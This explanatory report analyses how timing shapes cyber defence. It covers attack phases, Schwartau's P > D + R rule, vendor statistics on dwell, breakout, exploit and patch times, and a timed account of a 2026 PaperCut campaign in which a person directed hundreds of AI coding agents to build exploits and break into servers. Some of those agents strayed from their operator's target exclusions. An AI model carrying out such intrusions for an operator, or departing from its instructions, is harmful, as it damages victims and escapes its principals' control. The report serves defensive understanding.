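# Timing in AI Cyber Defence: Where Faster Models Change the Outcome, from Prevention to Forensics

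## The steps of an attack, the tasks of defence, and the clocks between them

Cyber defence means protecting computer systems and their data from people who try to break in. Most of it takes place inside organisations such as companies, hospitals and ministries, where a security team, often a small one, watches over hundreds or thousands of machines on one network. Some attackers sell what they steal, some spy for a government, and ransomware groups encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key.

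An attacker has to get in before stealing anything, and a defender has to notice an intruder before throwing the intruder out. Each step takes time, so much depends on which side finishes its next step first. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, established the practice of describing an attack as a chain of steps. It criticised traditional incident response for beginning only after an intrusion had succeeded. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, now sorts attackers' methods under fourteen headings, from reconnaissance to "impact", but an ordinary intrusion is easy to follow with fewer.

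### An ordinary intrusion

A fictional wholesaler has three hundred office computers. Its staff log in from home through a gateway, a device between the internet and the company's network. The gateway's software has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Here, a malformed request gets past the password check. An attacker writes an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, and runs it against the gateway.

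Initial access is the moment an attacker first gets into a victim's system, by whatever route. A stolen password can be enough, and so can a convincing telephone call. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes criminals who ring IT help desks and talk their way past the login checks.

The first gateway an attacker breaches is seldom the goal, so the next stage is lateral movement, which MITRE describes as exploring the network and passing through further systems and accounts to reach the target. Intruders may do this with valid passwords and the network's own tools, which makes them harder to spot. On the way they look for accounts with more rights, which they commonly get through weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, according to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. On a Windows network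 the most valuable account level is domain administrator, which controls all of the organisation's Windows machines and users.

With that level of control, the intruder can copy the wholesaler's customer records elsewhere, encrypt its files, or do both. According to Kutscher, ransomware groups now also attack backups and the systems that run virtual machines, so that the victim has to choose between paying and rebuilding.

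### What the defender has to do

Against this chain the defence has eight tasks, or phases.

1. Find and fix flaws. The software's maker or an outside researcher finds the vulnerability, and someone writes a corrected version, if possible before any attacker knows of it.
2. Install fixes. The wholesaler puts the corrected software on its own gateway. Where it has to wait, it can use a workaround, a manual change that protects the system for the time being.
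3. Detect the intrusion. Systems produce logs and other records of activity on them, together called telemetry. Detection software searches the telemetry for suspicious patterns and raises alerts.
4. Triage the alerts. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and handles alerts, decides whether to close each alert or pass it on for investigation.
5. Contain the intrusion. Responders stop it from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account.
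6. Evict the attacker. They remove every foothold the attacker has, including any hidden program or spare account left behind for a return visit.
7. Restore systems. The IT staff rebuild machines and bring data back from backups.
8. Reconstruct the attack. Investigators work out how the intruder got in, what they touched and what they took.

The order is not strict, because investigators need some of the reconstruction before they can evict an attacker. They cannot remove a foothold they do not know about. Official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups much the same work under broader headings. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) treats "Protect" as preparation and "Detect", "Respond" and "Recover" as the response. The 2012 version could treat response as occasional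 work for a separate team, usually finished in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### The clocks

Security companies time parts of this sequence, and their measures are easy to confuse. The wholesaler's case, with invented times, keeps them apart.

On day 0 the maker of the gateway software publishes the vulnerability together with a fix. The first known attack using the vulnerability hits another company on day 3. At nine in the morning on day 8, an attacker who specialises in breaking in gets into the wholesaler's gateway, and five minutes later transfers the access to a second group that specialises in ransomware. At 9:45 the second group moves from the gateway to a file server. Nobody at the wholesaler notices anything until nine o'clock on day 10, and the IT staff install the fix on day 14.

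| Clock | Starts at | Stops at | Wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Publication of the vulnerability, or of its fix | First known use in an attack, anywhere | 3 days |
| Time to patch | Release of the fix | Installation on the organisation's affected systems | 14 days |
| Hand-off time | Initial access by one group | Transfer to a second group | 5 minutes |
| Breakout time | Initial access | Attacker's first move to another machine | 45 minutes |
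| Dwell time | Initial access | First detection of the intrusion | 2 days |

Time to exploit is measured for a vulnerability across all attackers, whereas the other four clocks are measured for a particular victim. It can also be negative. If the first attack had come four days before the fix, the time to exploit would have been minus four days, and the vulnerability would have been a zero-day, one that attackers use before a fix is available. Averages can also fall below zero, because Mandiant counts attacks both before and after the patch date, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes. The measure uses the first *known* attack, but victims often do not publish dates and some attacks go unnoticed. Mandiant's analysts, writing for Google Cloud, therefore call their estimates conservative, and the real intervals are probably shorter.

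A known exploited vulnerability (KEV) is a published vulnerability with evidence of use in real attacks. CISA and the security firm VulnCheck keep separate lists of them. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out CISA's criteria. The flaw must have an entry in the public CVE register, there must be reliable evidence that someone has used it, or tried to use it, in an attack, and the affected organisations must have a clear action they can take. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't count as an attack, and neither does a researcher's demonstration exploit. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts because the attacker meant it to succeed.

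Breakout time and dwell time both start when an attacker gains access, and both have settled definitions. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time from initial access to movement onto another system, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. Dwell time excludes the defender's response, so an organisation can detect an intruder within an hour and still take a week to remove them.

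### Protection, detection, reaction

The American security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a way of setting the two sides' times against each other. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, and in a book soon afterwards, argued for judging a defence by time, as banks judge a vault by how long a cutting torch needs to get through the door. The rule is a single inequality:

P > D + R

Protection time (P) is how long the attacker needs to succeed, detection time (D) is how long the defender needs to notice the attack, and reaction or response time (R) is how long the defender then needs to stop it. The defence holds as long as P is greater than D + R.

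Suppose the wholesaler had had better monitoring. The intruder needs 45 minutes to get from the gateway to the file server, so P is 45. An alert appears after 5 minutes, so D is 5. An analyst takes 15 minutes to judge the alert and another 10 to cut the gateway off from the network, so R is 25. D + R is 30, and the server is safe with 15 minutes to spare. If the attacker uses a faster tool that needs only 20 minutes, the same defence fails. If software then cuts the analyst's 15 minutes to 2, D + R drops to 17 and the defence holds again, with 3 minutes to spare.

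Waiting can make up most of R. Schwartau divides R into notifying someone, that person's journey to a place where they can act, and the repair itself, and points out that lunch hours, motorways and weekends can all add delay. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), which turns the rule into a formal game between attacker and defender, opens with the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight that headed for Geneva in February 2014. Detection was easy because the co-pilot, who was the hijacker, told ground control. But the plane landed at 6:02 a.m., and the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m.

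The weak point of the rule is P. A locksmith can time how long steel resists a torch, but nobody can say how many minutes a company's network will hold out against an attacker with unknown skills and perhaps an unknown exploit. Schwartau conceded this in a column for *Times Higher Education*, calling protection "unmeasurable". The proposed remedy was to set P to zero, which assumes that protection fails at once. The owner then asks how much an attacker can steal during the exposure time, E = D + R. This question is useful, but it no longer provides a test that a defence can pass. Farhang and Grossklags looked for measured values in a public database of security breaches. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, 150 had an exact detection time, but only 5 had an exact time until data left the victim, which was their nearest substitute for P. They judged that too little timing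 data was being collected.

Theft causes a second difficulty, because it can be nearly instantaneous. If the gateway itself holds valuable data, P is the time it takes to copy a file. Palo Alto Networks' *39 Seconds* (2026), an article from a company that sells defensive products, puts the interval between initial access and data theft at 39 seconds. No human team reacts that fast. A company with intact backups can undo an encryption, but it cannot undo the theft of its customer records. Against a theft this fast, only the first two tasks, fixing the flaw and installing the fix, would have helped. Schwartau acknowledged that the rule applies unequally to secrecy, integrity and availability, and wanted each measured separately.

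The formula also assumes that detection happens at some point, and it doesn't cover the work after containment, which includes eviction, restoration and reconstruction. A reviewer for the website Attrition recommended Schwartau's book *Time Based Security* to managers but found no practical method in it for a working network. That seems fair. The formula is best used to ask which of the three times has changed, and by how much.

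### Where an AI model can enter, and where it cannot

A model can search code for vulnerabilities and draft fixes, which shortens the first task up to the point where a person has to accept the change. Much of the world's software is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse it, and volunteers maintain a large part of it in their free time. They have to check that each proposed fix works and breaks nothing else, and receiving fixes faster does not give them more time to do this.

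How quickly a fix is installed depends mostly on other people's schedules. A model can list the machines that run the affected software, put the urgent ones first and carry out the update, but the wholesaler still has to test the new version with its other programs and find an hour when the gateway can go down. Skipping the tests saves time, but an untested update can break the order system. Schwartau noted early on that patches take effort and do not always work.

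Detection and triage look more promising, since both consist largely of reading. A model can go through logs faster than any analyst and collect what else is known about a suspicious login before anyone opens the alert. But the logs it needs may not exist. Kutscher points out that network devices such as gateways and routers often cannot run ordinary security tools and have little storage, and that many organisations delete their logs after ninety days. Reconstruction is affected most, because the record of how the intruder got in may be gone before anybody looks for it.

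To contain an attack, the model has to act as well as read. If the organisation gives it the necessary permissions, it could isolate a machine or disable an account within seconds of deciding to. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that the decision to shut down a critical service may rest with the leadership. A contract may also restrict what an outside security provider can switch off without approval. One reason for such limits is that isolating a machine by mistake can stop a hospital ward or a warehouse, just as an attack can. However, time spent waiting for approval counts towards R like any other delay.

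During eviction and restoration, a model can search every machine for the traces found on one and write the scripts that rebuild the rest. Storage and network speed still limit how fast the data can be copied back, and someone has to decide when the systems are clean enough to switch on.

A faster model therefore helps only as far as the slowest remaining step allows. If the analyst's 15 minutes shrink to 2 but the manager who must approve the isolation takes an hour to answer the phone, the wholesaler saves 13 minutes and still loses the server. The limiting phase is the slowest defensive task, which determines how well the whole defence keeps up, and it can differ between organisations.

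Like defenders, attackers face delays and have AI models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The question is whether attackers gain an advantage under capability parity, when both sides can use equally capable AI models.

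## A timed example: the PaperCut attacks of August and September 2026

PaperCut is a program that schools, universities and offices use to manage printing and charge for it. Many customers run it on their own server, usually on the same Windows network as their other machines. Between 31 August and 2 September 2026, an attacker broke into at least 440 of these servers with the help of AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task step by step and runs commands itself. GreyNoise (2026), a security company that lures attackers onto sensors it controls, published a timeline of the campaign, much of it timed to the second.

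### The days before

The attack needed two vulnerabilities. One let a stranger change the program's settings without logging in, and the other let them run code on the server through those settings. Someone was already using both when PaperCut's Australian maker first heard of the problem. Huntress, a security firm with PaperCut users among its customers, dates one intrusion to 26 August and says it lasted under two minutes (*PaperCut Actively Exploited*, 2026). The vendor's timeline starts at 9:42 a.m. Australian time on 27 August, when a customer in education reported a compromised server, according to its chief executive's account in PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026).

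The company published an advisory the same day and told customers to take their PaperCut servers off the public internet. According to the update log in PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026), the first emergency fix came out at 2:10 the next morning, 16 and a half hours after the report. To release it that fast, the engineers skipped their usual manual tests on real printers. A second version with further protection followed that evening.

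The time to exploit was therefore about minus one day, which makes these flaws zero-days. Even a customer who installed the first fix within minutes had been exposed to the earliest attackers, and a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside. For this reason NCSC (2026), the Dutch government's cyber security centre, urged every organisation whose PaperCut server had been reachable from the internet to check it for signs of a break-in.

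### The campaign by the clock

The attacker in GreyNoise's timeline started four days after the advisory, with an empty workspace.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | Attacker downloads the advisory and the fixed and unfixed versions of PaperCut | 0 |
| 15:54 | Agents compare the versions and develop exploits | 1 h 10 min |
| 16:35 | Agents build a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server | 1 h 50 min |
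| 18:39 | First code runs on a real victim's server, in Australia | 3 h 55 min |
| 21:00 | Attacker has domain administrator at the same victim | 6 h 15 min |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign starts: 11 organisations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour | 17 h 45 min |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems entered | 32 h 27 min |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in on the timeline | 49 h |

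The attacker went from nothing to a first victim in under four hours, but did not have to discover the flaw. Comparing the fixed version of the software with the unfixed one shows where the flaw was. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a running bulletin from another security company, had carried a technical overview since 28 August, and by 31 August a public testing toolkit included a ready-made exploit. The attacker first searched for published exploits, and later used the public one where the home-made version was unreliable. So the four hours are the time it took to turn a known flaw into a working attack, and they cannot be compared with the time needed to find a new flaw.

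The timeline has no entries between 21:00 on 31 August and 07:00 the next morning, when the attacker refined the list of targets. GreyNoise believes the attacker is a Russian speaker, and in Moscow those ten hours run from midnight to 10 a.m., so the attacker may have been asleep.

### The agents and the person directing them

The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, which executes commands and feeds the results back to a model. The model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise counts hundreds of agents.

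A person directed them. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026), based on files the security company recovered from the attacker's server, describes progress notes in which an assistant reports to a user. The user requested particular tasks, stopped a long scan that was going badly, and later specified which countries to leave out. GreyNoise's timeline also shows that the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue at 16:04 on the first day. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. In SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026), GreyNoise says that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of human interruptions. Both can be right, since a person can set the direction while making very few of the decisions.

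The speed of the model probably had little to do with the most quoted figure, 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Blackpoint Cyber found that the program behind the mass attack was conventional automation that could work on 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times. A skilled programmer could have written it years ago. The agents did the work around it, which used to take up an operator's days. One file from 1 September sorts 291 failed targets by cause: 161 had reached the last step of the attack without returning a result, 60 had run code but failed to create an administrator account, 56 had rejected the change of settings, and the rest had mostly timed out. Later runs could then focus on particular kinds of failure. After one repair to the way the program connected to servers, the attack succeeded on eight more targets.

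The agents also did things the attacker presumably did not want. The target list was supposed to exclude 28 countries, including Russia and China. By GreyNoise's count, 20 of the 440 systems were in excluded countries, including 9 in South Africa and 5 in Brazil. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents deviated.

### How far the attacker got

The security company Field Effect estimated that about 1,000 PaperCut servers were reachable from the internet. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, a later study of the exposed files by the company Hunt.io, gives a similar figure of 1,005 hosts in the attacker's pool of candidates. If both figures are roughly right, the attacker got into more than two in five of all reachable servers.

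The attacker took credentials, such as stored passwords, from 280 of the 440 systems (64%) and secrets belonging to the operating system or the Windows domain from 147 (33%). The attacker gained domain administrator rights at only 12 victims, fewer than 3%. This took between 5 and 144 minutes, and at one high school in the United States it took 7.

GreyNoise reports delays of several days between initial access and domain administrator at some victims, which seems inconsistent with the 144-minute maximum unless that range excludes waiting time. The count of 12 may be one too low, because the timeline shows the attacker reaching domain administrator at the first victim, in Australia, but the table of victims by country shows no such case there.

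More importantly, the 12 are a poor measure of how well the other victims defended themselves. Some held out, and endpoint security, the protective software on individual machines, blocked several of the attacker's tools. But GreyNoise attributes the delays to the attacker's inaction, and the attacker had not finished. When Hunt.io examined the files, it found packaged data on 46 Windows domains and 45 victims with a working connection back into their networks.

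Nobody has established what the access was for. A Blackpoint Cyber analyst told The Hacker News (*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances*, 2026) that the method was consistent with gaining initial access, but the evidence did not show whether the attacker was selling it. No hand-off to another attacker has come to light, so there is no hand-off time to report.

### What would have changed the outcome

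Nobody can rerun the campaign against better-prepared victims, so each of the following answers is an inference from the published times.

**Patching within three days** would probably have protected many of them. The second emergency version came out on 28 August at 10:42 UTC, so a customer who took exactly three days to install it would have finished on 31 August, four hours before the attacker downloaded anything. The first version was a weaker defence because attackers could get around it. Rapid7 reports that the second closed that gap, but later warned that neither version gave full protection. The third, which closed further routes that PaperCut had seen in real attacks, came out on 1 September at 08:22 UTC, eight minutes before the mass campaign began, so no customer could realistically have installed it in time.

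Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracks ran version 23 or older. The vendor offered no emergency fix for those versions, so customers running them had to upgrade to a newer product line first. Others had reason to hesitate because the early fixes broke some customers' logins.

**Taking the server off the public internet** would have been more reliable, and PaperCut had recommended it from the first day. It required no new software and worked for every version, because the attacker reached the servers from outside. Of the measures considered here, it would most likely have prevented the most break-ins. However, it cut off access for people outside the organisation's network, which some customers could not accept.

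A web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the server, offered them some protection. At 17:01 UTC on 1 September, one run by Cloudflare stopped an attempt on a server behind it. This is a single observed case, and a filter tuned to one form of attack may miss another. Hunt.io's study describes a second way in that the attacker had tested, which did not depend on the same login flaw.

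Isolating the server within five minutes of an alert would have been too late to protect the credentials, which the agents began collecting within a minute of the mass launch, but it might have saved the rest of the network. Suppose that monitoring software raised an alert one minute after the break-in and somebody isolated the server five minutes later. Detection and reaction would take six minutes in total, so by the rule P > D + R, a victim would keep its domain only if the attacker needed more than six minutes to take it. The high school, where the attacker needed seven, would have kept its domain. The victim that fell in five minutes would still have lost it, and the one that took 144 minutes would have kept it even with a much slower response.

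Few schools have anyone ready to react within five minutes, and at 08:30 UTC it was 4:30 in the morning in New York. An automatic system, or a model with permission to act, would have had to isolate the machine. That permission is easy to grant for a print server, since a false alarm would interrupt printing for some hours. PaperCut's advisory mentions cases in which customers' endpoint software automatically stopped the intruder and isolated the machine.

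**Closing older flaws** would have blocked one of the three routes to domain administrator that GreyNoise observed. On that route the agents used two Windows vulnerabilities from 2021 that the victims had never patched. On another, they used privileged credentials recovered from the PaperCut server itself. The third needed no further flaw, because the organisation had installed PaperCut on the machine that controls its Windows domain, or ran it under a domain administrator's account. Those victims had almost no protection time left once the attacker was in, and only a different set-up, chosen long before August, would have helped them. GreyNoise's summary does not give the number of victims for each route, so patching the 2021 flaws could have helped anywhere from one victim to most of the twelve.

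The attacker's delays gave even slow defenders time to respond. A victim who noticed the break-in on the second day could often still have changed its passwords and rebuilt the server before the attacker returned. PaperCut advised wiping the server completely and restoring a backup from before the first suspicious activity. GreyNoise and several incident-response companies worked around the clock to notify victims, some of whom must have had no earlier warning. But the delay was the attacker's choice, and an operator with more agents or more interest in the victims could have avoided it.

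**Keeping records** would have done the least to speed up the defence on the victim's own network, but the most to help everyone else. In the attack of 26 August, the intruder's program deleted the server's main log after running. The customer who made the first report had isolated its machine almost at once, which preserved the logs and gave PaperCut's engineers their first hint of where the flaw was. A second organisation in the same region reported a similar attack at 5:05 that afternoon. It had captured more data, which let the engineers reconstruct much more of the attack, and they released the first fix nine hours later.

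## How fast attackers and defenders move, and what the figures measure

GreyNoise timed the PaperCut campaign to the second, but one campaign cannot show whether attackers in general are getting faster. Most figures that cover many intrusions come from companies that sell security products. These companies time different events in different groups of victims, and some of their best-known figures seem to contradict each other.

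### Who collects the figures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigating targeted attacks during 2025. Its cases lean towards victims who can afford a specialist incident response firm and intrusions bad enough to need one. CrowdStrike (2026) sells software that protects machines, accounts and cloud systems, and takes its breakout times from what its threat hunters and analysts see. Its average breakout time covers only "eCrime", meaning intrusions for money, and excludes espionage.

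Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a wider base, pooling incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. This edition examines more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its patching figures draw on data from companies that sell tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Two of them have published their own accounts, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). These companies' customers scan their machines for known flaws, so the figures leave out organisations that do not scan, which are probably slower to patch.

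VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) analyses the 495 vulnerabilities added to the company's known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list in the first half of 2026. Seventy-nine organisations were each the first to report an attack on at least one of them. Patchstack, which concentrates on plugins for the website software WordPress, was first most often, and website software makes up a third of the list.

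| Clock | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, median | 14 days (2025) | 11 days (2024) | Mandiant |
| Hand-off time, median | 22 seconds (2025) | more than 8 hours (2022) | Mandiant |
| Breakout time, average | 29 minutes (2025) | about 48 minutes (2024) | CrowdStrike |
| Time to exploit, mean | minus 7 days (2025) | minus 1 day (2024) | Kutscher, for Mandiant |
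| Time to exploit, median | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) | VulnCheck |
| Time to patch, median | 43 days (2025) | 32 days (2024) | Verizon |

The sellers' conclusions tend to suit their products. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes for Qualys that only "machine-speed pipelines" can close the patching gap, and Qualys sells automated patching. VulnCheck's finding that attackers use few of the published flaws is less alarming, but it also suits VulnCheck, which sells a list of the flaws they do use. The numbers are still worth considering, but these interests are a reason to check what each company counted before accepting its conclusions.

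### Dwell time can rise while attackers speed up

Dwell time can rise while breakout time falls, because an intruder can reach a second machine within half an hour and then stay hidden for four months. The rise in dwell time is still surprising, since victims are getting better at noticing intrusions. In 2025 they found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43%.

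Mandiant attributes most of the rise to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Espionage groups made up 16% of the clusters of attacker activity that Mandiant saw in 2025, double their 2024 share, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

Invented numbers show how a change of this kind can push the median up by itself. Suppose an investigator handles eleven intrusions a year.

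| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal intrusions, dwell time in days | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 15, 18, 20 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 14, 16 |
| Median, criminal | 10 | 6 |
| Espionage intrusions, dwell time in days | 130, 150 | 100, 110, 120, 130 |
| Median, espionage | 140 | 115 |
| Median, all eleven | 11 | 14 |

In the example, detection got faster for both kinds of intrusion, but the overall median still rose from 11 days to 14 because espionage cases increased from two to four. Nobody outside Mandiant can work out how much of the real rise came from such a change in the mix of cases, because the published shares are based on clusters of attackers, and one cluster may account for many investigations. Kutscher also names attackers' growing skill at evading defences as a cause.

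Dwell time can be measured only once someone detects the intrusion, so the 2025 median leaves out break-ins that were still hidden at the end of that year, including some of the longest. If defenders get better at searching old gateways, they will find intrusions that are years old, and this improvement in defence will raise the median.

Short dwell times can be misleading too. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A gang that encrypts on day 3 instead of day 10 cuts the dwell time by a week, even though the victim's defences are no better.

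The starting date of an intrusion may also be unknown. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that attackers place on network devices, lasted 393 days on average. By then the early logs are often gone, so investigators can only count from the oldest remaining trace.

### What happens in 22 seconds, and in 29 minutes

The fall in hand-off time from more than eight hours to 22 seconds mostly reflects a new business arrangement, not a thousandfold gain in how fast attackers work. Groups that broke into a network used to offer their access for sale on an underground market, and finding a buyer took hours. According to Mandiant, such groups now often work directly with a partner and install the partner's malware or tunnel (a hidden connection into the network) during the first infection, so the partner has access almost as soon as they do.

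The hand-off time does not measure when the damage begins, because the second group uses the foothold "on their own timeline", in Mandiant's words. The ransomware crew may connect that afternoon or the next week. But defenders have lost the period when only the less dangerous group had access. The figure also applies only to the minority of cases that involve two groups. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise by another group in 10% of all the intrusions Mandiant investigated, and in 30% of those involving ransomware.

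Breakout time comes closer to measuring how fast attackers work. CrowdStrike reports a 65% increase in speed, which implies that the average time fell by about 40%, from about 48 minutes to 29. The fastest breakout of the year took 27 seconds, which is a poor guide to a typical intrusion. In another intrusion, attackers began stealing data within four minutes of initial access.

The average breakout time can also fall without any attacker working faster, because it leaves out intruders who are stopped on the first machine. If five intruders would need 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 minutes to break out, their average is 48 minutes. If better monitoring catches the slowest one before it breaks out, the average of the remaining four is 30. Nobody has shown that this explains CrowdStrike's figure, and a fall of this size probably includes some real acceleration. But an average over successful breakouts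 doesn't reliably measure how fast attackers are across all attempts.

### Minus 7 days and plus 80 days

Mandiant's mean time to exploit implies that attackers typically strike a week before there is a fix, while VulnCheck's median implies that they take almost three months after publication, but both figures can be right.

Part of the gap comes from the difference between a mean and a median. If the first known attacks on five vulnerabilities came at minus 300, minus 110, 80, 100 and 195 days, the mean is minus 7 days and the median is 80. The two long-running secret attacks pull the mean below zero, but the median would be the same however early they began.

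The real figures also come from different sets of flaws and start from different days. Mandiant counts from the day the patch is released, while VulnCheck counts from the day the flaw's CVE entry is published. According to Qualys, the 2024 edition of the Google estimate was based on 112 vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. VulnCheck had 495 for half a year, including 55 that were more than four years old when the first evidence of an attack appeared. An old flaw in a neglected plugin pulls the median up, and investigators who handle targeted attacks would be less likely to notice it.

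The choice of flaws matters just as much when estimating how many are attacked before publication. VulnCheck finds evidence of an attack on or before publication day for 23.4% of the flaws on its list. CrowdStrike puts the share attacked before disclosure at 42%. Qualys's figure is exactly half, from a group of 52 flaws selected because their attack histories were complete, and it concedes that this may favour high-profile flaws. Attacks seem to come earlier in samples with more high-profile flaws.

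In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known attack fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests faster attackers, but the share attacked on or before publication day also fell, from about 29% in 2025, which suggests the opposite. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers the 884 vulnerabilities first seen in attacks during 2025. Between that year and the first half of 2026, the share attacked 1 to 31 days after publication rose from 9% to 15%, and the share attacked more than a year after publication fell from 36% to 30%. These shifts lowered the median even though zero-days made up a smaller share of the total.

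Some of the fall in the median may have little to do with attackers. The number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in half a year. When a large share of known flaws is new, more of the flaws under attack will be new too, so the median falls even if attackers take as long as before on each one.

Figures for recent flaws are also biased toward short delays. A study written in May includes an April vulnerability that attackers used within a day, but leaves out one they first use in December. If attacks began at random times within a year of publication, a researcher who looked after one month would see only delays of a month or less, and would report a median of about two weeks. *The 2026 Verizon DBIR shows vulnerability management has become a remediation problem*, from Cogent, another security vendor, cites a fall in time to exploit from 125 days in January 2025 to 10 hours in April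 2026. If Cogent grouped the flaws by month of publication, this bias alone would produce much of that fall.

### Forty-three days, for the quarter that get fixed

Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's KEV list in 2025, down from 38%, and that the median time to full resolution was 43 days. These figures look incompatible because, if three in four vulnerabilities were never fully fixed, the middle one has no fix date and a median over all of them would not exist.

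The 43 days must therefore cover only vulnerabilities that organisations eventually fixed, a limit Qualys notes in its methods appendix. The count also starts later than in the definition of time to patch given at the start. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the full report as measuring from detection, the day a scanner finds the flaw on the organisation's own machines, which can be well after the fix came out. Forty-three days is thus the typical time from detection for the better-handled quarter of cases. The time for all cases is longer, by an unknown amount.

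Qualys gives a different median, 9 days from detection, and says that organisations had closed 91% of the latest year's records by the end of its observation period. Each record is one vulnerability on one machine. Verizon's "fully" appears to mean every affected machine in the organisation, so one unpatched laptop is enough to keep a vulnerability from counting. If a vulnerability affects fourteen machines and each independently has a 91% chance of being patched, the chance that all fourteen are patched is about 27%. This is close to Verizon's 26% only by coincidence, since real machines are not independent and Verizon's data come from more contributors than Qualys. But the example shows how a company can patch nine in ten machines and still fully fix only one vulnerability in four.

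Qualys tracks every record from a fixed starting point, including those never fixed, and measures the share still open after a given time. In the latest year, 35% of affected machines were still open to a vulnerability four weeks after CISA listed it, up from 27% the year before. Twelve months after listing, 9% were still open, up from 5%. These shares are better evidence than any median that patching got worse. Cogent misquotes the 35% as the share still open four weeks after detection, rather than after CISA's listing.

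Qualys found that the average time from detection to closure fell from 32 days to 24, while the share of records closed fell from 96% to 91%. Qualys takes the shorter average to mean that organisations worked faster on the flaws they fixed. That may be true, but the average excludes open records, so it could also have fallen because more of the slowest cases were left unfinished.

Verizon blames the decline on the extra load. The median organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11, according to CyberScoop. Qualys' records grew by 78% in a year, partly because they cover more organisations. Qualys finds that the share of cases organisations close within a week of detection has hardly changed in four years, at around 40%. runZero's *Beyond bugs*, by a former head of vulnerability response at CISA, quotes Verizon's researchers as wondering whether this is a limit, a "speed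 of light" for patching.

The 43 days and VulnCheck's 80 aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that defenders usually win by five weeks. VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's, and of the 61 flaws VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines, CISA had listed only 12. The 80 days also include flaws that attackers ignored for years, while the 43 leave out all unfinished patching.

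Qualys finds that defenders were too slow for 88% of the 52 famous flaws it studied. It compares the time of the first attack anywhere in the world with the average organisation's patching time. A first attack may hit only one victim, so many organisations that patched "too late" may never have been attacked through that flaw.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

CrowdStrike is confident that AI is speeding up attacks. Adam Meyers, who leads its work on attackers, says that "AI is compressing the time between intent and execution". As evidence, CrowdStrike reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025, and describes a criminal group that used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster. Such scripts could plausibly save minutes after a break-in. The 89% figure is weaker evidence, because it counts the activity of groups that use AI, whatever they used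 it for. Attributing the 19-minute fall in average breakout time to AI would require comparing intrusions with and without it, and CrowdStrike announced no such comparison.

Mandiant saw attackers use AI to do reconnaissance, deceive people and write malware, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. That finding concerns why attackers got in, and an intruder who enters through a careless help desk may still finish sooner with a model's help. Mandiant and CrowdStrike therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest.

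Verizon's analysis of what attackers asked AI for found that the median attacker used it for 15 documented techniques. Most of the AI-assisted malware did what existing programs already did, with a median of 55 known examples for the same function. Less than 2.5% of it involved techniques with one known example or none. So AI was giving attackers few new abilities. It may well have saved them time on old ones, but Verizon did not measure that.

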